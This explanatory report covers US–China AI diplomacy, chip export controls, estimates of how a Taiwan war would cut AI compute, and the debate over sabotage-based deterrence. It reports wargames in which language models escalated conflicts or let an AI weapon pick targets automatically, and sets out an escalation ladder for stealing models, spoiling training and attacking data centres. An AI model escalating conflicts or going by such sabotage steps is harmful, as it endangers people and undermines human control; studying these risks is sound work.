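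The AI talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. American officials set modest goals. One told Radio Free Asia, in *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024), that the two sides would exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems and that no "deliverables" should be expected. According to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, a Reuters report, officials also said that American policies were not up for negotiation, which ruled out the subject China most wanted to raise.

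Both governments called the discussion constructive, but each used its public account to complain about the other. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) mentions American concern about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". In the Chinese readout, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, China took a "stern stance" on American restrictions and called for the United Nations to lead on global AI rules. The two sides announced no agreement and no date for another meeting.

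Four people who attended have since given a blunter account to the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes the failure to mismatched expectations, because the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese had brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. The official lists of participants suggest a slightly less sharp contrast. A diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese side, but it also included officials from the science ministry and the internet regulator.

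Chinese officials may have had two reasons for their attitude. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that China's leaders were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match human abilities across the board, so they found the talk of losing control abstract. He also said they tend to see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". The chip controls can explain the suspicion but not the lack of interest. Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks for the State Department, doubts that the lack of interest was real, since Chinese researchers follow American AI closely. If he is right, the delegation showed little interest mostly as a bargaining tactic.

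### Taiwan arms sales and arms control, July 2024

Two months after the Geneva talks, China again suspended talks with the United States because of Taiwan. The two governments had held talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and Washington wanted another round. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China would "hold off" on another round because the United States had kept selling weapons to Taiwan despite repeated protests. Lin said that Washington was entirely responsible and that talks could continue if it respected China's "core interests".

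*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists the sales the United States had approved since the November talks: $375 million of military electronics and support, $300 million of spare parts for F-16 fighters, and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle above a target before striking it. Congress had also provided $2 billion in military financing. Beijing saw the sales as arming a part of China and breaking the 1982 communiqué on reducing them, while Washington held that the Taiwan Relations Act required them. The State Department replied that China was following Russia's example in letting other disputes block arms control. In a statement carried by VOA, it said this "increases the risk of arms race dynamics".

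Arms sales are unlikely to be the full explanation. In August 2023 the Biden administration offered Taiwan military financing for an arms transfer for the first time, and China still came to the talks that November. China had another reason to avoid the subject. RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, cites estimates that China had about 500 nuclear warheads and was adding to them quickly, while the United States had 3,708. China was catching up, so it had little to gain from talks that might slow it down. The Taiwan sales may have been the reason, or they may have made it easier for China to defend a decision it already favoured.

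China did not extend its July decision to AI, although RSIS had warned in May that nobody could fully separate talks on AI from the general state of relations. On August 27 and 28, Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Beijing. Wang again told the United States to stop arming Taiwan and suppressing Chinese technology. But they also agreed to arrange a second round of AI talks, according to the Chinese press release translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*.

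That round did not happen before Biden left office in January 2025. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to take up the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested". According to an opinion column republished by Jewish World Review, official AI safety talks stopped for two years before the two sides agreed in 2026 to resume them. The dispute over Taiwan closed military, climate and arms-control channels between 2022 and 2024, but there is no public evidence that it closed the AI channel, and the change of government in Washington did more damage to that channel.

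### The nuclear statement, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) reports that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same words in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). The United States had been pressing China to make this commitment since before Geneva. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement together before.

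The presidents agreed on less than the American version suggests. In that version, they also affirmed the need to improve AI safety and stressed that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The Chinese version includes neither point, only a general wish for more cooperation and "AI for good".

The nuclear statement covers only the decision to launch, not the systems that warn of an attack or recommend a response. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles would still meet its requirement of human control. The statement has no means of verification, and neither government had announced a plan to let a machine decide, so it may not have changed what either would have done. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, acknowledges that it may sound like "low-hanging fruit", though he has also called it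 "a breaking of the seal". Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the dialogue's results as modest and the nuclear statement as the most significant of them.

Three weeks before the Lima summit, the United States approved nearly $2 billion of arms for Taiwan, including an air-defence system. This was more than the June sales that preceded China's refusal to discuss arms control. At the summit, Xi named Taiwan and China's "development right" among four red lines, but he still agreed to the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, which required China to give up very little. China seems to have decided case by case whether to make cooperation depend on Taiwan, according to how much it wanted what was on offer.

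### Whether the controls make AI safer

Supporters of the chip controls argue that a comfortable lead lets a country be careful. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that democracies with a clear lead could use part of it to learn how their models work before building more powerful ones. In the 2013 race model, this argument holds if the controls increase the lead proportionally more than they increase enmity.

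There is good evidence that the controls slowed Chinese developers down. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* quotes Remler saying that leaders of China's top laboratories were still complaining about a shortage of compute in 2026, and that some thought they might never catch up. These leaders have some reason to exaggerate the shortage, because they want the controls lifted, but they also have reason to play it down, because they want to impress investors. Chinese AI companies are also held back by having far less money than their American competitors, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, points out.

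Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and the author of a book on AI, argued in 2026 after a visit to China that the chip controls had not worked and that the two countries should negotiate on AI safety as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons, according to The Wire China. Chinese developers also have ways to make up for missing chips. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. It said the copying also removed safeguards, but it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the practice. If copying does remove safeguards, controls that push developers towards it could leave more unsafe models in circulation.

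There is much less evidence that anyone has used the lead over China to be more cautious. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta compete with one another, and a lead over China does not ease that pressure at home. The government did not ask them to slow down either. One clear exception is Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, which Anthropic limited to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could repair their software first. That precaution was more useful because no Chinese company had released an equivalent, but the advantage may be brief. Singer expected in May 2026 that Chinese models would soon have comparable skills.

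Critics of the controls say that they increase hostility between the two countries. The Geneva meeting supports this view, because Chinese officials used much of the only official talks on AI to object to the controls. China also retaliated in trade. For instance, a day after the December 2024 revision, it banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. But the diplomatic damage was limited. China agreed to AI talks a month after the 2023 revision. At the press conference where Lin announced the suspension of arms-control talks over Taiwan, a reporter also asked him about planned chip restrictions. He condemned them but did not suspend any talks in response.

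The critics' argument about self-sufficiency is stronger. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese foundry SMIC, which American officials had hoped to keep from making such chips. In May 2024 China set up a fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, to invest in its chip industry. The government had pursued self-sufficiency since at least 2015, when it published its industrial plan Made in China 2025, so the ambition predates the controls. But the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers they would previously have avoided, and those sales help the suppliers improve.

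The critics conclude that China therefore has less to lose if a war destroys Taiwan's factories. The share of Taiwan's exports going to mainland China and Hong Kong did fall, from about 44% in 2020 to about 32% in 2024, although much of the change came from American demand for AI servers. But nobody has shown that this makes Beijing more willing to use force. China cited speeches by President Lai as its reason for holding large exercises around Taiwan in May and October 2024, and its leaders talk about Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty. China might be a little more cautious if it still bought its best chips from TSMC, but the effect is probably small compared with that of the other losses a war would bring.

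Some people have proposed that the United States loosen its chip controls and sell China better chips in return for stronger safety commitments. The deal would give Beijing something it has asked for at every meeting. Singer thinks Washington should refuse in 2026, as it did in 2024. The United States could not take the chips back if China broke its promises, and outsiders would struggle to check whether it had. Singer also argues that the two countries can now talk about extreme risks without such a deal, because China has begun to take them seriously. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder called the results similar to his company's.

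American chip policy has changed several times since 2024, but Washington still tries to keep it separate from AI safety. In September 2026 the United States proposed that it and China warn each other of serious AI incidents, and it left chip controls out of the offer. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept.

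## Estimates of what a war over Taiwan would do to AI, 2022–2026

A war over Taiwan would reduce every country's supply of leading-edge chips, unlike American chip controls, which reduce one country's. The size and length of the drop would depend on what China did to the island and on the state of TSMC's factories afterwards, so an estimate for "a Taiwan war" is of little use without a specific scenario.

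### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

The mildest case is a quarantine, in which China claims the right to inspect traffic to and from Taiwan but lets most of it pass. In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics described how one might begin. Beijing could announce a new customs authority, send its coast guard to stop selected ships, and require planes to disclose their cargo or land in China first. TSMC could keep making chips, but Beijing might gain a say over who received them.

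A quarantine of Taiwan could become more severe if private companies stopped serving the island. Analysts cited in Fox News' *Hormuz chaos sparks warning China could strangle Taiwan without firing shot* argue that drills, inspections and restricted zones might be enough to drive away insurers and shipping firms. Taiwan is particularly vulnerable to losing fuel shipments. It gets 30–40% of its electricity from natural gas, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), and the gas arrives by ship.

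A blockade would stop nearly all traffic, so finished chips could not leave and chipmaking materials could not arrive. Bloomberg Economics expects that chip stocks elsewhere would run out within weeks. But the factories would still be standing and could resume exports once the blockade ended, though this might take months if they had been idle. China has rehearsed a possible blockade in military exercises, according to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026). Bloomberg Economics still considers a total blockade unlikely, because it could lead to war without giving China control of Taiwan.

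An invasion could destroy or shut down Taiwan's chip factories even if neither side aimed at them. Many military targets are close to industrial centres, cyberattacks could cut off the factories' utilities, and engineers might refuse to work under siege. Production would have to move to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants abroad. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) expected this to take years, because other factories have no spare capacity and engineers have to rework a chip's design before a different factory can make it. Estimates of the delay vary widely. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report that estimates other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion that predicts chip production at the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The second figure assumes that the world would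 also have to replace lost tools and engineering skills.

China might also capture the factories intact and still get few chips out of them. Chipmaking depends on yield, the share of chips on each disc that work, and TSMC's engineers know how to keep it high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that Chinese engineers who did not know TSMC's exact processes could run the factories at a viable yield. The factories also need imported gases such as neon, and spare parts and support from foreign toolmakers. Those toolmakers could disable their machines' software remotely, and the United States could extend its export controls to the island. Taiwanese staff might leave or sabotage the equipment, and some analysts have proposed planning for this. Even after a peaceful takeover, investors might stop paying for new factories.

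Bloomberg Economics estimated the economic cost of three of these levels of conflict:

| Scenario | Lost output of advanced electronics | World GDP, first year | US GDP | China's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher tensions, no major crisis | None assumed | −0.2% | −0.2% | −0.6% |
| Blockade lasting a year | 60% | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% |
| US–China war | 75% outside China | −9.6% | −6.6% | −11% |

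The war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, more than the 2008 financial crisis or the Covid-19 pandemic did. In the model, industries cut output in line with the fall in chip supply, since a car or phone that lacks one essential chip cannot leave the factory. The model then adds a shock to financial markets and lost trade, including a complete end to trade between the United States and China.

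The model behind these estimates assumes that the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. It also omits a Chinese ban on mineral exports and may understate how far AI shares would fall, so the American loss could be larger. If every industry that uses chips stopped, world GDP would fall by more than 15%. Even in the standard war scenario, South Korea would lose 23% of its GDP, and harm to its memory-chip makers would damage a second part of the AI supply chain.

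### The stock of compute after a 90% cut

Chips already in data centres would keep running if chipmaking halted, so the effect on AI depends on how large the existing stock is compared with yearly additions. The research organisation Epoch AI measures both in H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, so a chip rated at twice the H100's speed counts as two.

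The world had about 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and that new sales are growing about 2.5-fold a year. At these rates, the stock would reach roughly 40 million by the end of 2026 and, without a war, grow by another 64 million in 2027 and 160 million in 2028.

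If a war began on January 1, 2027, and new supply fell by 90%, the additions would drop to 6.4 million in the first year and 16 million in the second. The 90% figure comes from *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an essay that assumes the United States and China would have only their domestic chips, about a tenth of the former world market.

| Millions of H100-equivalents | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
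|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 40 | 104 | 264 |
| New supply down 62% | 40 | 64 | 125 |
| New supply down 90% | 40 | 46 | 62 |
| No new chips | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With a 90% cut, the stock of compute is 55% smaller after one year of war than it would have been without the war, and 76% smaller after two. It still grows, but at the end of 2028 it is only as large as it would otherwise have been in mid-2027, a delay of about 18 months.

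The 62% row uses Bloomberg Economics' estimate of Taiwan's share of the world's capacity for cutting-edge processors in 2024, including those for phones and PCs. The 90% row is probably closer for AI, because TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips. But it may still be too optimistic, since it assumes the surviving factories expand as fast as the industry did before the war. If their output stayed at a tenth of the rate at the start of the war, the stock would be only 44 million after one year and 48 million after two.

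Chips also wear out, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips. This omission makes little difference while the stock more than doubles each year, but it would make a large difference in a war. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, the 4 million lost in 2027 would cancel out most of the 6.4 million added.

The developers of frontier models might not feel the shortage immediately. They use less than half the world's AI compute, and much of the rest belongs to big cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. OpenAI or Anthropic could keep growing for a while by renting a larger share, if they could pay for it or if the government ordered the owners to provide it. Developers could also keep looking for ways to get more from the same chips, as DeepSeek did under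 the export controls.

### Who would lose more

China's economy would probably suffer more than America's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to chip supply shocks at 2.7 times that of the United States, based on tables that trace how much each industry buys from the others. Bloomberg Economics' estimates give a similar ratio for a blockade, 2.8, but only 1.7 for a war.

The American lead in AI compute is much larger. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. At those shares, the United States would have about 29 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and China about 4 million. Other estimates of China's share range from about 5% to about an eighth. The lower estimate, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, leaves out chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, while the higher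 one, from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, includes them.

The United States could keep most of this lead for two years even if it received no new chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, which works out to under 1 million H100-equivalents. If Huawei doubled its output in 2027 and again in 2028, it would add at most 6 million over those two years, and China's stock would reach 10 million, still about a third of America's. This calculation leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers, but in other ways it overstates China's compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. China would also lose its legal and illegal chip imports. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025.

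TSMC's Arizona plants would help the United States, but perhaps less than their size suggests. Processors made there still need memory and packaging, and Bloomberg Economics expects the loss of Taiwanese materials and packaging to disrupt chip production outside Taiwan.

This result would reverse if China could run the captured factories. If it ran TSMC's plants at a fifth of the AI output expected for 2027 and kept all the chips, it would gain more than 11 million H100-equivalents a year, nearly three times its stock at the end of 2026. If the United States still received nothing, China would overtake it in about two years. The balance between the two countries therefore depends more on whether captured factories would run than on any other assumption here.

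### The Iran war as a smaller supply shock

Chipmakers faced a real supply shock in 2026. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, and most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. This cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium, which chip factories use to cool silicon wafers. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%.

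In April, Epoch AI concluded that AI chip production would probably continue even if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for many more months. TSMC uses about 8% of Taiwan's electricity, but its 2024 power bill was around $3 billion, less than 3% of its revenue. Power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten production. Chipmakers could also outbid most other buyers of helium. Epoch AI expected more trouble for planned data centres in Europe and Asia, which have thinner profit margins, and for those in the Gulf, where Iran had attacked Amazon and Oracle facilities. It also thought that Gulf states might have less money to invest in AI.

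Epoch AI found in November that the world's AI compute had still grown 2.6-fold in a year, which fits this forecast. This is a weak test, because the forecast was about a much longer closure and the United States and Iran agreed on a ceasefire in early April.

The Iran war is a poor guide to the effects of a blockade of Taiwan. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz made some of TSMC's supplies scarcer and more expensive, but TSMC has operating margins above 50% and can pay more. A blockade would cut off those supplies no matter how much TSMC offered to pay, and would also stop it from exporting finished chips. Chatham House therefore expects a Taiwan crisis to do far more damage to the world economy than the Gulf conflict.

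### Forecasts of an invasion and its effects

Bloomberg Economics thinks war is probably not imminent, because a failed invasion would be a disaster for the Communist Party, but it thinks the risk is rising. It considers higher tensions short of a crisis the most likely of its scenarios over the next five years.

Forecasting sites have given fairly high odds of an invasion. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, which dates from between mid-2025 and mid-2026, reports that users of Manifold, where people mostly bet play money, put the chance at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Its author thought the first figure was a little high and bet against it. In May 2023, forecasters on another site, Metaculus, had given 29% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. These numbers deserve only moderate trust, because the participants have little at stake and such invasions are too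 rare to show whether their forecasts are accurate.

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included the possibility of a war over Taiwan in a forecast of AI progress. They estimated a 0.4% chance that "transformative AGI", meaning AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, would arrive by 2043. They listed ten conditions for its arrival, including that war did not derail progress. They gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones held, and multiplied these together.

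To estimate that term, they began with a 2021 estimate by six experienced forecasters, who put the chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan at 14% over five years. If the risk stays constant, the chance over 15 years is 1 − 0.86³, or 36%. They also considered other wars and the possibility that AI progress would give states a motive to attack, and settled on a 40% chance of severe war by 2042. They thought such a war had a 75% chance of delaying transformative AGI past their deadline. Their probability of derailment is therefore 0.4 × 0.75 = 30%, which leaves a 70% chance of avoiding it.

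The 75% depends on how close AI is to the goal when the war starts. A delay of two or three years could make developers miss the forecast's deadline if they would otherwise have finished in 2041, but not if they would have finished in 2032. Someone who expects transformative AI much sooner than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did should lower that figure. Cutting it to 25% would raise the chance of avoiding derailment from 70% to 90%. The estimate also doesn't measure safety, because it counts even a delay that prevented a disaster as a failure to reach AGI.

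In 2025, Joel McGuire and Lily Ottinger estimated that an invasion of Taiwan would add about 1.5 percentage points to the risk that a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Experts put the total risk at about 20% and skilled forecasters put it at 9%, so those 1.5 points would account for between 8% and 17% of it. McGuire, who did the analysis, forecasts conflicts as a hobby and claims no expertise on Taiwan.

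Nuclear war makes up 0.9 points of the estimate. McGuire and Ottinger thought the United States had a 50% chance of intervening after an invasion of Taiwan, and a war between the United States and China had a 5% chance of becoming nuclear. Multiplying these by a 37% chance of an invasion within a decade, the top of the range they cite, gives 0.37 × 0.5 × 0.05, or about 0.9%.

The other 0.6 points come from the loss of cooperation between the United States and China on AI and engineered diseases. The calculation starts from a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2100, 7% from AI and 3% from biology. McGuire and Ottinger assume that people could prevent 40% of this risk, that three quarters of the prevention would need international cooperation, and that 65% of that cooperation would depend on the United States and China. About 2 percentage points of risk therefore depend on the two countries cooperating.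 An invasion would reduce the prospects for cooperation by a third, adding about 0.64 points. AI accounts for about 0.45 of these if they are divided in proportion to the starting risks.

The two figures perhaps should not be added together. The nuclear figure already allows for the chance that China never invades, while the cooperation figure seems to assume an invasion. Multiplying the cooperation figure by the same 37% would reduce it to about 0.2 points and the total to 1.1. A more serious problem is that the estimate leaves out chips. Readers pointed out that a large change in the supply of compute might affect AI risk more than anything McGuire and Ottinger had counted, and that nobody could be sure whether it would raise or lower the risk.

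### Whether a delay would make AI safer

A war might reduce AI risk, the argument goes, because developers with fewer new chips would take longer to build dangerous systems, giving researchers more time to learn how to control them. By the calculation above, they would have about 18 extra months after two years of war.

This view assumes that a chip shortage would slow dangerous capabilities more than safety research. That is possible, because researchers could keep studying existing models on the chips they already had access to. But they would have to compete with everyone else for those chips during a deep recession and perhaps a collapse in AI investment. The view also assumes that progress would not speed up again once factories reopened. Developers who had spent the war making their software more efficient might advance very quickly when new chips arrived.

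The opposing view is that a war would remove the conditions developers need to use time well. A contributor to the discussion of *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* argues that the loss of Taiwan's chips could leave China with about as much compute as the United States. Neither country's leading developer would then have a lead to use if it discovered that its AI was misaligned, meaning that the AI was pursuing aims its developers had not intended. The calculation above suggests that China would need more than two years to match US compute unless it captured working factories. The argument also depends on developers using a lead for safety, and there was little sign of that between 2022 and 2024.

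*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes a different danger. If American or Chinese leaders came to see advanced AI as decisive during a war, they might start secret military projects and attack each other's factories and data centres, leaving little room for safety research or any agreement on AI. This depends on leaders paying that much attention to AI, and according to the essay, a war could well begin before they do. In that case, American leaders might not value their country's lead in compute highly, and could agree to loosen export controls or share chip technology as part of a settlement.

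In the 2013 race model, a war that halved the leader's lead from 0.2 to 0.1 and doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8 would raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 88%. These numbers are invented, and the model does not include time, so it leaves out the main benefit claimed for a delay. But the example shows that the extra months would have to produce very good research to make up for a more hostile race.

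The loss of cooperation is harder to weigh. The United States and China had agreed on very little about AI by the end of 2024, so a war then would have destroyed few arrangements. McGuire and Ottinger's estimate is instead about cooperation that might develop over the rest of the century.

A war over Taiwan looks most helpful to AI safety if it is short, leaves the chip factories intact and does not make either government think of AI as a weapon, but such a war would also delay AI the least. Long delays would come from destroyed factories and prolonged fighting between the United States and China, the conditions in which militarised AI and nuclear escalation are most likely. A long delay does not seem worth those dangers, even to someone who cares only about AI risk.

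### A wargame in the Taiwan Strait

A crisis over Taiwan would also force governments to decide how far to trust military AI. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, tested whether the quality of an AI weapon affects such decisions. They divided 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia into 48 teams. Each team played senior American officials advising the president in an imagined 2026 crisis, in which a US aircraft carrier group meets many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait.

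The game had two moves. In the first, the teams recommended a response and set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly told them that the weapon's accuracy was high or low, and that its crew was well or poorly trained. In the second move, every team learned that the president had used the weapon, whatever they had advised, and that it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams then had to respond to China, which the researchers randomly portrayed as trying either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

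China's conduct changed the teams' choices. The accuracy of the weapon and the training of its crew had no statistically significant effect on them.

This result gives limited support to the idea that politics can matter more than technical quality in a crisis. With 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The two influences also appeared in different moves, so the players never weighed them against each other. People who are asked how to respond to China would be expected to pay attention to what China is doing. The players also only read a description of the weapon's accuracy, and officers who had seen it fail in exercises might have been more cautious.

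Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate teams of players in the same game. As with the human players, China's conduct affected the choices of all three models, and the weapon's accuracy affected none of them. Crew training affected only GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

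The differences could matter in a real crisis. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than people to let the AI weapon select targets automatically. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when its instructions included the president's priorities, which put the lives of American service members first and avoiding escalation third. The simulated players rarely disagreed with one another, and describing them all as strict pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices.

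Lamparth and colleagues concluded that governments should be cautious about following strategic advice from such models or giving them autonomy. They also cited a study by Rivera and others (2024), in which language models that acted on their own tended to escalate conflicts and get into arms races. Developers have since replaced all three models with far more capable ones, so their behavior is weak evidence of how the systems that armed forces could use in late 2026 would behave. The finding about the human teams does not depend on which model was current.

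## The debate over racing, deterrence and preventive attack, 2025–2026

A government may attack a rival's AI projects if it expects them to give the rival a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. AI might provide that advantage by locating every submarine and mobile launcher in an opponent's nuclear force, or by designing missile defences that no retaliation could get through. Either would leave the weaker state unable to deter its rival, so it would have to act before the rival gained the advantage.

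Nobody knows whether AI can provide such an advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent. But governments act on what they believe, so a mistaken belief that AI provides this advantage could start a war as easily as a correct one.

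Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, model a state deciding whether to attack a rival that it fears will use an AI advantage to subjugate it. The decision depends on three quantities: the harm from war (c), the harm from subjugation (V), and the probability that the rival will subjugate the state if it waits (p). The expected harm from waiting is pV, so the state does better to attack if p is above c/V. If subjugation would be five times as bad as war, that threshold is 20%. The model assumes that attacks always succeed. If they succeed only half the time, the state suffers the war and may still be subjugated, so the threshold doubles to 40%.

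### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that fear of preventive attack could itself deter states from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. In their account, a state that built superintelligence and kept control of it could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of it could destroy them by accident. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project either way, and if every state expects sabotage, none has much to gain from trying to build it. The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers in the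 Cold War.

Their escalation ladder runs from spying to open conflict:

1. Spies read an AI developer's messages and break into its employees' devices.
2. Hackers or insiders steal the model, quietly spoil its training or make its chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly delete code, or shut down data centres and the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike data centres or power plants.
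5. The conflict widens to attacks on many data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states could usually stop short of physical attacks, so they want governments to improve their cyberattacks. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so sabotage could be mistaken for an ordinary failure.

Deterrence would also require some cooperation. Each side has to know what would make the other act, so that it doesn't mistake a cyberattack on one project for the start of a general war. The authors say governments should build large data centres far from cities and should not try to make them invulnerable, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. To tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, they suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a developer's code and report only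 whether it complied. Governments would also have to keep large numbers of chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which might not respond to threats. The authors see the standoff as temporary and hope it would lead to slow, jointly supervised development of superintelligence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* denies that it advocates attacks and compares its role to that of the analysts who described nuclear deterrence. The denial is partly fair, but the paper advises stockpiling cyberattacks, which goes beyond description. It is also inconsistent about whether mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) exists. Its abstract says that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, while an FAQ answer says that it "may soon exist".

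### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Nuclear deterrence depends on an unmistakable event, the launch of a weapon, and MAIM has no equivalent. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, which they distinguish from AI-assisted research. A company could cross that line gradually by handing over a little more work each month, and Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents have arguably begun the process already. A government that announced a red line here would struggle to tell when somebody had crossed it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and call setting thresholds a "wicked" problem, one that needs constant adjustment and has no final solution.

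A rival's AI progress is also hard to observe. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or designing a more powerful model. Rendall and colleagues point out that planes and missiles are easy to count by comparison, and that even a developer's own tests of an AI system are often wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI companies is easy, because at most of them an unknown flaw in iPhones or in the messaging program Slack would be enough. They add that the threat of sabotage gives governments a way to demand inspections. Spying would probably reveal a lot, but less once companies tightened their security, as they would if they expected sabotage.

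Sabotage might also fail, as Wildeford and Delaney argue in a 2025 essay, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". A developer that keeps copies of its code and models would lose money and months to an attack, but could then restart. This is a much weaker deterrent than the loss of cities in a nuclear war, and a state that wanted superintelligence badly enough might accept several such setbacks. If the attack is covert, engineers may also mistake it for a fault and repair it without learning that another government objects to the project.

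Hendrycks and colleagues respond that a determined attacker can keep escalating. Developers could not easily escape by moving underground, because building there would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Even then, insiders could do damage, and rivals could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

This reply makes the threat more powerful but also more dangerous to carry out. The leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either one starting a war over activity that looks harmless. They think politicians may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely but leave governments unprepared for the technology. As a counterexample, they cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war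 to stop a change in the balance of power. They expect governments to take similar risks if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

The historical cases that Hendrycks and colleagues cite give only limited support to MAIM. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the US government considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries built the bomb. Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment, was actually used, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. These cases suggest that states often consider preventive attack but seldom attempt it against an equal.

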